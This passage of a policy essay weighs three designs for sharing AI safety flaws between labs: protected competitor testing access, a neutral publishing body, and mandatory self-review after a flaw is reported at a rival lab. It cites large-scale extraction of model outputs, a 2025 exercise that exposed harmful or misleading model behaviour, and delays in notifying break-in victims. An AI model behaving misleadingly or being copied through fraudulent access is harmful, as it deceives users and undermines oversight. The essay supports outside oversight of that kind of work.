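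Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law than the one the state passed, at a time when regulation was politically unpopular. That makes pure opportunism unlikely, but a lab can sincerely want a rule and also know that it already complies. A better test of its motives is whether it supports rules that would expose its own weaknesses, such as an outside check on how quickly it tells victims about a break-in.

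### Three designs

One proposal is for a lab's terms to protect competitors' access for safety testing, so that Anthropic, for example, could not decide alone whether OpenAI was evaluating Claude or copying it. The number of queries is a rough way to distinguish evaluation from copying. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Chinese labs took more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's own study of value conflicts used about a fiftieth as many queries.

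A cap on queries would not stop a competitor from training on a few well-chosen answers, so the tester would also have to delete what it collected. With those limits, protected access would probably reveal more harmful or misleading behaviour in released models, as the 2025 exercise did, but it would have uncovered none of the five incidents of 2026. Extending it to internal models and transcripts would let a competitor read the information that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and no lab is likely to agree to that.

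Competitors could also look for flaws but leave publication to a neutral body, which would reproduce the finding, set one timetable for everyone, check whether other companies had the same flaw, and publish. The competitor would lose the control over timing and wording that Brave had when it tested Perplexity's browser, but it could still have a motive to search. In the invented example of companies A and B, most of A's gain came from 3,000 customers who left B when they learned of the flaw, and they would learn of it whoever published it. A would lose that gain only if the body found the same flaw in A's product, or if B fixed the flaw before publication and persuaded its customers to stay.

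The neutral body would need funding from outside the labs, a right to publish that the labs can't revoke, and enough staff to reproduce findings quickly, now that AI models can produce thousands of reports. A government institute has some of these advantages, but it answers to a government that may want its own country's labs to look good. METR has the expertise, but its access to a lab's internal evidence still depends on the lab.

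The events of July 2026 most strongly support a third design, in which every frontier lab must check its own models and records whenever someone reports a serious flaw at another lab. Anthropic did this voluntarily after the Hugging Face incident. It began its review on 23 July, notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. No lab had to investigate a competitor, share secrets or make an agreement that antitrust law might forbid. The rule would also cover flaws that labs share, which competitors have reason not to pursue, and it would work equally well if a victim or an academic made the first report.

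A lab compelled to search its records might search less carefully than one that had chosen to, and even a voluntary search can miss things. Anthropic's review of 141,000 transcripts missed an incident that a later, much larger review confirmed. A useful rule would therefore require each lab to publish what it had searched, including searches that found nothing, and to let an embedded evaluator examine a sample of the records. It would also need a threshold, since a lab that had to repeat its tests for every jailbreak posted online would have little time for other work. The rule should also set a deadline for telling victims, counted from the day the lab finds the break-in, so that they do not wait a month for an email as Services Australia did.
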